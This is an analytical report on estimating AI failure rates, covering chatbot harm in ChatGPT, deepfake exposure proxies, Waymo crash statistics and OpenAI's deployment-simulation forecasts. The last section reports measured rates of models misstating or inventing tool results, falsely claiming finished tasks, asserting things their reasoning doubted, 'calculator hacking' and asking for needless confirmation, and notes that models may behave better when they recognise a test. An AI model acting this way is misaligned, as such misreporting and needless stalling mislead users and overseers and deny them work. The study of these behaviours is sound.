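Weighting the three percentages by the shares in the last column gives about 33% for 2025, or 4 million harmful conversations out of 12 million. The 2024 figure was 60%, or 2.4 million out of 4 million.

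### How much the result depends on exposure

The trend in the rate depends far less on the exposure estimates than this long calculation suggests. Mengesha and colleagues obtained the harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. Dividing the harm by exposure again cancels most of what went in. If *w* is a month's share of the year's conversations and *b* is the share of undesired responses in that month, then

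harmful conversations / all conversations at risk = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂

The 0.15%, the 18% and the total number of users don't appear in this formula. If the true weekly share were 1.5%, there would be ten times as many conversations at risk and ten times as many harmful ones, but the rate would still be 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The 2024 figure is the estimate from OpenAI's tests.

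User numbers affect the failure rate only by determining how conversations are spread over the months of 2025. If use had not grown that year, the rate would have been 40% instead of 33%, because a smaller share of the conversations would have taken place after the improvements. Smaller errors in user numbers have little effect on the rate. A straight line from 300 million ChatGPT users in January 2025 to 850 million in December gives 600 million for July, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* puts the July figure at 700 million. Using that figure would raise estimated exposure for the year by about 8% and the failure rate by only one percentage point.

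This makes the trend robust to errors in the user figures. It also means that the only real evidence for the trend is OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The exposure estimate is still needed to estimate the number of harmful conversations and to conclude that this number rose.

The ratings come from deliberately difficult conversations. They also don't cover models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption.

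OpenAI's own figures differ on the size of the improvement. A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. But when clinicians compared answers to challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Reducing the 60% by 52% gives 29%, and if that rate applied from August onwards, the rate for 2025 would be about 43%. However, OpenAI estimates that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% after the later update, which is close to the fall from 20% to 8% in the calculation. There is therefore good evidence that the rate fell, at least for ChatGPT, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

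The unit adds another complication. The study's risk event concerns whole conversations, while Mengesha and colleagues describe the ratings as shares of *responses*. Suppose a conversation has ten responses that matter, each with an independent 8% chance of being bad. The chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

If each response had a 60% chance of being bad, a conversation would almost certainly contain at least one bad response. A study that counted conversations with any bad response would then find a fall from about 100% to 57%, while the ratings suggest a fall from 60% to 8% per response. Responses in the same conversation are not independent, so the true difference between counting conversations and counting responses is probably smaller.

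### Extending the figures to other companies

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that applying ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot became riskier as ChatGPT's share of use declined. Suppose ChatGPT accounted for 60% of all at-risk conversations in 2025 and failed in 33% of them, while other companies' chatbots still failed in 60% of theirs. The overall failure rate would be 44%.

The problem has grown since then. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports growing competition from Google's Gemini, and Google had not published a figure comparable to the 0.15% by May 2026. If ChatGPT now had half of the conversations at risk and failed in 8% of them, the overall failure rate would be 8% if its competitors were equally good, and 34% if they still failed in 60% of theirs. The competitors' failure rate could also be lower than 8% or higher than 60%.

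Separate estimates for different groups of users would help. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion chatbots, which companies design to be agreeable. Outside tests are also useful. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers. Some protections worked, but others failed, and some got worse with the new mode. The testers chose the prompts, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, but they are a reason not to assume that every update improves every kind of response.

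### The uncertainty weights

Mengesha and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that each harm estimate was probably within a factor of 2 of the truth and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. They drew random values within these uncertainties and sorted the results into classes, which produced the weights of 58.6% for falling harm per conversation (*mitigating*), 9.8% for rising harm (*escalating*) and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

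With the same assumptions, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and barely changes in 4%. The class percentages differ from these shares because the method subtracts 14% from 82% and treats the result, about 68%, as the confidence that the direction is right. It then divides that 68% between the two classes and labels the rest unclassifiable. By the study's own assumptions, 58.6% therefore understates the probability that chatbots had improved.

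The draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, although overestimating the number of users would raise both and leave their ratio unchanged. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, removing the shared error raises the mitigating weight to about 80%. But the factors are rough guesses, so 80% is hardly more trustworthy than 59%, and evidence about other companies' chatbots would improve the estimate more than refining the formula would.

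### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfakes

Sometimes there are no user figures to start from. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues' proxy for exposure was the number of stars that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark. Because old tools fall out of use, they halved each star's weight every 24 months.

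If a proxy doesn't grow in proportion to exposure, the error in the estimated change is easy to write down:

estimated change in rate = true change in rate × (growth in exposure / growth in proxy)

If the number of deepfakes triples while the stars double, a constant rate of harm will seem to have risen by 50%.

There is good reason to doubt that stars keep pace with use. Someone can star a tool without running it, or make thousands of fakes with it without giving it a star. The index also omits commercial websites and phone apps, which have probably become more important as the technology has spread beyond programmers. Abraham and colleagues chose the eight leading tools as of December 2025, so tools that were popular in 2018 and later disappeared are missing. Their absence would make early exposure look too low and the early incident rate too high.

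They also scaled the index to run from 10 to 100, which may cause further trouble. If the lowest month became 10 and the highest 100, the index grew tenfold no matter how much the number of stars changed. Multiplying every month's value by the same number would have been harmless, but stretching the index to fit a range changes its growth, and they modeled the expected number of incidents as proportional to the index.

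The choice of proxy matters most at the end of the series. The AI Incident Database recorded an average of 6.7 deepfake incidents a month from January 2023 to January 2025, and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025. Between these periods, the adjusted risk fell from 0.69 standard deviations above the historical average to 0.05, mostly because the index had risen so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful in proportion to their use or the index had simply grown faster than the incidents.

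They repeated the analysis with stars that lost half their weight every 6 or 12 months, and still found a lasting rise in risk, starting between September 2021 and February 2022 depending on the half-life. This suggests that the choice of half-life doesn't explain the rise. It doesn't test whether stars track use, because every version of the index relies on the same stars.

### Proxies that barely move

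Other proxies fail because they grow much more slowly than use. For wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the share of American jurisdictions whose police use the technology. Extrapolating from a 2020 survey of 268 cities, they estimated 25% for 2023 and 27% for 2024, a relative increase of 8%. But they also cite a report that police searches with one commercial tool doubled in a year. If wrongful arrests had risen by 50% and searches with all tools had doubled, the rate per jurisdiction would have risen by 39%, while the rate per search would have fallen by 25%.

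Their study of deepfake investment scams has the same difficulty. The easy measure of exposure is the number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, which has hardly changed since 2023. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from roughly 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, so complaints per internet user rose by about half. But scam attempts may have grown faster than complaints, which would mean that each attempt became less likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues thought this was more likely than not, but they had no count of attempts and declined to classify the trend.

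A proxy can also stop tracking exposure as it nears its maximum. In Santoro's hiring example, nearly all large employers already use applicant-tracking software, so the share that use it can hardly grow, even if the software comes to influence many more decisions.

The best way to check a proxy is to compare it with the real exposure for a period or place where that is known. A researcher might persuade one deepfake app to release its monthly number of videos and see whether the stars for similar tools grew at the same pace. If no such comparison is possible, calculating the rate with two very different proxies helps. If the rate rises with one and falls with the other, the data don't support a conclusion about the trend.

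### Usage data available in late 2026

Companies now publish more about how their systems are used than they did when Mengesha and colleagues began their study, but mostly not in a form that can be used to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It gives the shares of messages by topic, age group and whether they concern work, and ranks countries by messages per person. It doesn't give the total number of messages.

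The data also cover only accounts that individuals manage, and they exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Coding help has fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests, according to Rijo, but some programmers have presumably moved to Codex and similar agents. Someone who used the published share to estimate exposure to coding failures might therefore conclude that exposure was shrinking when it was growing quickly.

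Rare uses are hard to measure in these data because, according to OpenAI's *Data dictionary*, the figures come from a sample of 100,000 messages a month, with random noise added to protect privacy. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A month's sample would include about 50 such messages, which gives a margin of error of ±28% before the noise is added. For a state that sends 1% of the messages, the sample would average one every two months.

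Usage figures from different releases are not always comparable. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) gives 51.6% as the starting share of work requests. An earlier study with OpenAI researchers, described by PPC Land, put non-work messages at 53% in June 2024 and over 70% a year later, which leaves 47% and then under 30% for work. An analyst who joined the two series could conclude that work use had recovered, when the researchers may only have changed how they classify messages. OpenAI also warns that its future measurements of sensitive conversations may not be comparable with past ones.

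The growth figures in OpenAI's June 2026 release are more useful for comparisons. They give weekly users in each region relative to July 2023. But they leave out everyone under 18, so they can't be used to estimate teenagers' exposure.

The gaps are larger for agents. Estimating the rate of harmful deletions would require knowing the number of tasks in which agents could delete files, and ideally what they had access to and whether a person was supervising. A developer can get this information from its own logs, and Anthropic has published counts of transcripts from its logs, but outsiders have no regular series of such data. Even for chatbots, the 0.15% is a single estimate from October 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues had to apply to two years. A company could fill that gap by publishing each quarter how many conversations took place, how many involved a particular risk, and how many of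 those a reviewer judged to have gone wrong.

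## Comparing crash rates of self-driving and human-driven cars

Crash data from self-driving cars provide the best available test of whether analysts can use minor failures to estimate serious ones. American companies must report crashes of every severity, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes the miles its cars drive. Researchers can therefore calculate Waymo's crash rate at each severity and check whether early results for minor crashes matched later results for serious injuries.

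### RAND's calculation

In 2016 no company had driven its self-driving cars far enough to compare their crash rate with that of human-driven cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

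Measuring a death rate takes so many miles because deaths are rare. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* lists the human rates behind RAND's figures. For every 100 million miles people drive, there are 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes, or about 382 crashes including unreported ones. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one.

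Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much longer. If self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would cause about 43.6 deaths in 5 billion miles, compared with about 54.5 for human drivers. The difference of 10.9 just equals the one-sided 95% margin, 1.645 × √43.6. RAND therefore estimated that the demonstration would take 5 billion miles, or 225 years at its assumed pace of about 22 million miles a year. Even then, cars that really were 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing the test. An 80% chance would require about 11 billion miles.

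*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car technology companies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The inaccuracy makes little difference with 44 expected deaths, but it would matter for a much safer fleet with only one or two expected deaths.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested on a mailing list for safety engineers that crashes be counted instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars would still have them. Bishop argued that a hundred driverless cars driving 10,000 miles each could then show within a year that they crashed no more often than human drivers. This argument needs a stable escalation probability, which here is the chance that a crash kills someone. Thomas raised the problem of case mix, replying that the driverless cars would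 have to drive in the same conditions as human drivers, in the same proportions.

### Waymo's crash rates in 2026

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 51 million of them in the previous three months. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with a human benchmark, which is the rate at which human drivers crash in the areas where Waymo operates. The counts are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the benchmark.

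| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). It counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for the human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60%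 to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

### Early results and later ones

In the first study, *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries over one million miles, and two collisions severe enough to compare with a federal sample of police-reported crashes. The lack of injuries was weak evidence that the system was safer than human drivers, since drivers who average 2.8 injury crashes per million miles would have a 6% chance of having none over that distance.

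*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) first reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, and Waymo (2023) announced an 85% reduction compared with human drivers. The revised version gives 0.6, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of about 80%. The two Waymo rates correspond to about three and four crashes, so a difference of one crash lowered the estimated reduction by five percentage points. With four crashes where human drivers would have had 20, the interval for the reduction runs from 49% to 95%.

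The next table shows how the estimates changed as mileage grew. The figures for 22 million miles come from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, and those for 44 million from Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Those for 56.7 million come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, which summarises the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo published the later figures. Dashes mark outcomes these accounts leave out.

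| Driverless miles | Police-reported crashes | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | −55% | −80% | – | – |
| 22 million | −48% | −73% | −84% | – |
| 44 million | – | – | −83% | – |
| 56.7 million | – | – | – | −85% |
| 170 million | – | −82% | −83% | −92% |
| 220.6 million | – | −82% | −82% | −94% |
| 271.3 million | – | −82% | −82% | −95% |

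Most of the apparent improvement in injury crashes, from 73% to 82%, came from a change in the human benchmark. In October 2024 Waymo started to weight the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which raised the injury benchmark by 29%. Applying that increase to the figure for 22 million miles changes 73% to about 79%. The rise from 85% to 95% in the last column could be due to chance, because the first estimate probably came from two crashes and the second came from three.

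The early results for minor crashes correctly suggested that Waymo would cause fewer serious injuries, but they understated the reduction. Among human drivers, 58 (5.7%) of 1,024 expected injury crashes are serious. If the same share of Waymo's 183 injury crashes had been serious, there would have been about 10 serious crashes instead of 3. Chance alone would produce such a low number less than 1% of the time. The escalation probability therefore seems to be lower for Waymo than for human drivers, and a forecast that used the human value would have predicted more than three times as many serious crashes as occurred.

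This conclusion is fragile because two more confirmed serious crashes would make chance a plausible explanation of the gap. Recent cases may be missing, since Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains a police report that confirms the injury. The count was three in Waymo's March 2026 data and still three in June.

The mix of crash types is a good reason to expect a lower escalation probability, though. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end collisions therefore make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, and they tend to be milder. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 72% of collisions in which one car hit the side of another were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 20% of rear-end collisions. Driverless cars kept seat belts and airbags,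 as Bishop said they would, but the types of crash changed.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes, and the difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had at most one. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough.

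### Why minor crashes are hard to compare

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order*. Until June 2025 the order covered any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, even slight damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph, which usually means a scratch or a dent.

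Human drivers normally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those, for example to avoid higher insurance premiums. A robotaxi's sensors record every bump, and the company risks its business if it hides one.

Comparing all reported crashes of self-driving cars with only police-reported crashes of human drivers can reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues' sample contains 372 reported crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate when they counted only crashes of similar severity. The definition of a crash also matters in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024),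 which compares human and automated driving in San Francisco. Its rates for all recorded crashes range from 14 to 64 per million miles, depending on who was driving and where the data came from.

One solution is to raise the human rate to account for unreported crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the injury benchmark would be 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the adjustment, that number would be about 513.

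The adjustment is much larger and less certain for crashes that only damage property. Waymo puts the unreported share at 60% in one place on its website and 69.7% in another, and cites the same federal study for both. Suppose a fleet has 4 such crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3 that the police record. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the human rate to 7.5 with the first figure and 9.9 with the second.

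| Share of human crashes unreported | Estimated human rate | Fleet's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 33% higher |
| 60% | 7.5 | 47% lower |
| 69.7% | 9.9 | 60% lower |

The fleet could look worse than human drivers or more than twice as safe. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may also differ between cities, so a national estimate may be wrong for the cities where Waymo operates.

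Serious crashes need less adjustment for underreporting because people find them harder to ignore. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates of serious-injury or airbag crashes, partly because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. If human drivers fail to report some of these crashes, Waymo slightly understates how much lower its own rates are.

### Reading the crash reports

Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the companies' data instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They started with 1,692 records from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others, which described 977 different incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would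 have reported each one to the police. They counted the 159 (22%) for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe".

Their judgement was subjective, but they could partly check it using the companies' reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. Teoh and colleagues think this suggests their count is, if anything, too high. But because the "no" group is so large, the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion would lower the reduction from 68% to about 64%. Police may also be more likely to get involved when one of the cars has no driver.

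### The 2025 change in thresholds

NHTSA changed its order on 16 June 2025. Companies still have to report crashes with injuries, but they can now leave out other crashes with less than $1,000 of damage unless only one vehicle was involved or the automated car struck something. For example, a company can leave out a crash in which a van gently bumps its robotaxi, but it must report one in which the robotaxi gently bumps a parked van.

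The change could make a fleet look safer even if its driving stayed the same. Of the 577 incidents that Teoh and colleagues considered too minor for a police report, the automated car was the striking vehicle in only 46. Most such minor crashes would probably no longer appear in the data. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its overall crash rate, which includes crashes with minor damage, with a human benchmark because no human data follow the same lopsided rule. It expects no effect on its figures for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, since companies must still report all of those.

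To measure a trend in minor crashes, an analyst therefore has to treat June 2025 as a break in the data or apply the new rule to the older reports.

### Case mix and standardisation

Even with identical reporting, a safer fleet can have a higher crash rate if it drives on more dangerous roads. In the table, the self-driving fleet crashes 20% less often than human drivers on each of two roads.

| | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet |
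|---|---|---|
| Miles on the quiet road | 90 million | 10 million |
| Crashes on the quiet road | 90 | 8 |
| Crashes per million miles, quiet road | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Miles on the busy road | 10 million | 40 million |
| Crashes on the busy road | 50 | 160 |
| Crashes per million miles, busy road | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Crashes per million miles, both roads | 1.40 | 3.36 |

Overall, the fleet's rate is 2.4 times the human one, because it does 80% of its driving on the busy road and human drivers do only 10%. *Direct standardisation* removes this difference by applying both groups' rates to the same mix of roads. With the fleet's mix, the human rate would be

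0.20 × 1.0 + 0.80 × 5.0 = 4.2

crashes per million miles. The fleet's 3.36 is 20% lower. With the human mix, the fleet's rate would be 1.12 and the human rate 1.40, which is again a difference of 20%.

The choice of road mix matters when the fleet's advantage over human drivers varies by road. Suppose the fleet has 1.5 crashes per million miles on the quiet road, which is worse than human drivers, but still has 4.0 on the busy one. Its crash rate is 17% lower than the human rate when both are weighted by the fleet's mix of roads, but 25% higher when both are weighted by the human mix. The fleet would be preventing crashes on its current routes, but replacing all human drivers with it would cause more crashes.

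Teoh and colleagues' data show that this problem can also be small. Their overall human rate of 4.06 is weighted by where humans drive, mostly Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there instead gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, almost the same as the original 68%.

### How the benchmarks adjust for place, road and time

Waymo standardises in much more detail, dividing each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there. Introducing this method raised the human benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injury crashes, because passengers tend to order rides in dense areas where crashes are common. The results therefore apply only to the places where Waymo drives.

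To make road types more comparable, Waymo and IIHS both leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, but some differences probably remain. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. If Waymo's cars use slower streets even within the same neighbourhood, that may be another reason fewer of their crashes cause serious injuries.

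Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. If Waymo's share is higher because it does more of its driving at night, adjusting for the time of day would make its record look better.

The two rates must also use the same unit. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so in 2022 American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. A company's crash rate is based on how many of its own vehicles crash, so the matching human rate is 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

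In San Francisco, the human benchmark depends heavily on the method used. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the 47% increase for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and made no adjustment. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes, and theirs gives 76%. Teoh and colleagues also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars, 0.31 per million miles compared with 0.67, which narrowed the gap between the two results.

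However, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. Californian police records omit many crashes without injuries, which is why Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main results in June 2025. These omissions would also explain why 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The 35% figure therefore probably understates the improvement.

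### Criticism and replies

Waymo chooses the benchmarks for its own comparison, but it uses public crash reports and publishes the data needed to repeat its calculations. In 2024 two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted the company about its data, which led to some of the revisions it made that October. One of that month's revisions was to count injuries of unknown severity, which Waymo had previously left out.

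Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash rates can't include harm that occurs without a crash, such as when a robotaxi delays an ambulance. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data omit untouched vehicles too. This makes the comparison fairer but could hide a problem specific to robotaxis. If one stopped without warning and the two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count against Waymo.

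Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. Human-driven cars are also older on average, and newer cars have better safety features. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

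Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, 31 of which involved an empty car. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone inside. Empty cars therefore account for part of the reduction in injuries. But Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that most of the reduction has another cause.

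None of these results applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for them. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes before the company took them off the road in 2023, but without the mileage nobody can say whether that was a lot for the distance they drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company. This can show that an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes are rear-end collisions, but not whether the fleet has more of them per mile.

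Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. A bad update could raise the crash rate for a few weeks without much changing the average over 271 million miles. The company relies on separate tests to decide whether each new version is safe to release.

### Conditions missing for chatbots and software agents

Comparisons of this kind are not yet possible for chatbots or software agents, partly because there is no objective marker of how severe their failures are. Airbag deployment is such a marker for cars because it doesn't depend on the company's judgment of the crash. Permanent loss of a customer's data might serve a similar purpose for coding agents, but there is no obvious marker for bad advice from a chatbot.

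Car crashes also leave several independent records, because the police, the other driver and an insurer may each describe the same collision. When an AI agent deletes the wrong file, the only record may be in a private log. Zheng and colleagues note that companies often treat reliability data as proprietary and academic researchers rarely have comparable systems to test.

A mile is a roughly comparable unit of driving for a person and a robotaxi, and governments already estimate how many miles people drive. For generative AI, Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring errors per task instead of failures over time. But no public agency counts how many tasks human programmers complete, how hard those tasks are or how often they end in a deleted database. Even with complete logs from an AI company, researchers could not tell whether its agent was safer than the people it replaced.

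A developer could create its own benchmark by giving human programmers and an agent the same random sample of tasks, with the same permissions, and counting the destructive commands each group issued. Using the same tasks would remove differences in task mix, and recording every command would remove differences in reporting. But the sample would have to be large. If human programmers issued one destructive command per thousand tasks, showing that an agent issued half as many would take about 46,000 tasks in each group.

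## Failure rates measured in language model logs

A developer that logs its model's conversations can audit a random sample of them instead of waiting for users to report failures. The sample size is the exposure. Because a sample of hundreds of thousands of conversations is too large for people to read, the developer usually uses a *grader*, another language model with written instructions for recognising a particular failure.

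Logs exist only for models that people already use. Before a release, developers have mostly relied on difficult test prompts, which show how a new model handles hard cases but not how often such cases come up. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a method they call *deployment simulation* to try to forecast failure rates before release.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

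1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add them to the list of categories.
4. Grade every reply for each category with fixed instructions. The share that fails is the forecast.
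5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and compare the two rates.

For example, a user may have asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train time. The simulation deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has GPT-5.4 write one instead. The grader then checks whether GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools returned.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They tracked 20 categories of failure, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. The sample excludes business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, so the rates may not apply to them.

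Models rarely mistake real conversations for tests. When asked to classify examples, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of conventional tests. This is an advantage of using real conversations, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make conventional test results look too good.

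### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 category-model pairs, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rates.

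The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The prompts in that category had produced no failures from either model, so they predicted no change.

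Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

The simulation did not significantly improve on the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

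The table shows some of its successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting information as true despite reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
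| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. The scoring method gives common behaviours the most weight, so the error on fabricated facts had a large effect. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better total score.

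The simulation had earlier looked better because the registered forecasts mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this clerical error raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66. Williams and colleagues also changed their method after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results, so the forecasts were blind, though not made entirely in advance.

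### The calculator hacking forecast

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model presents a browser calculation as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, compared with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, so a developer would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

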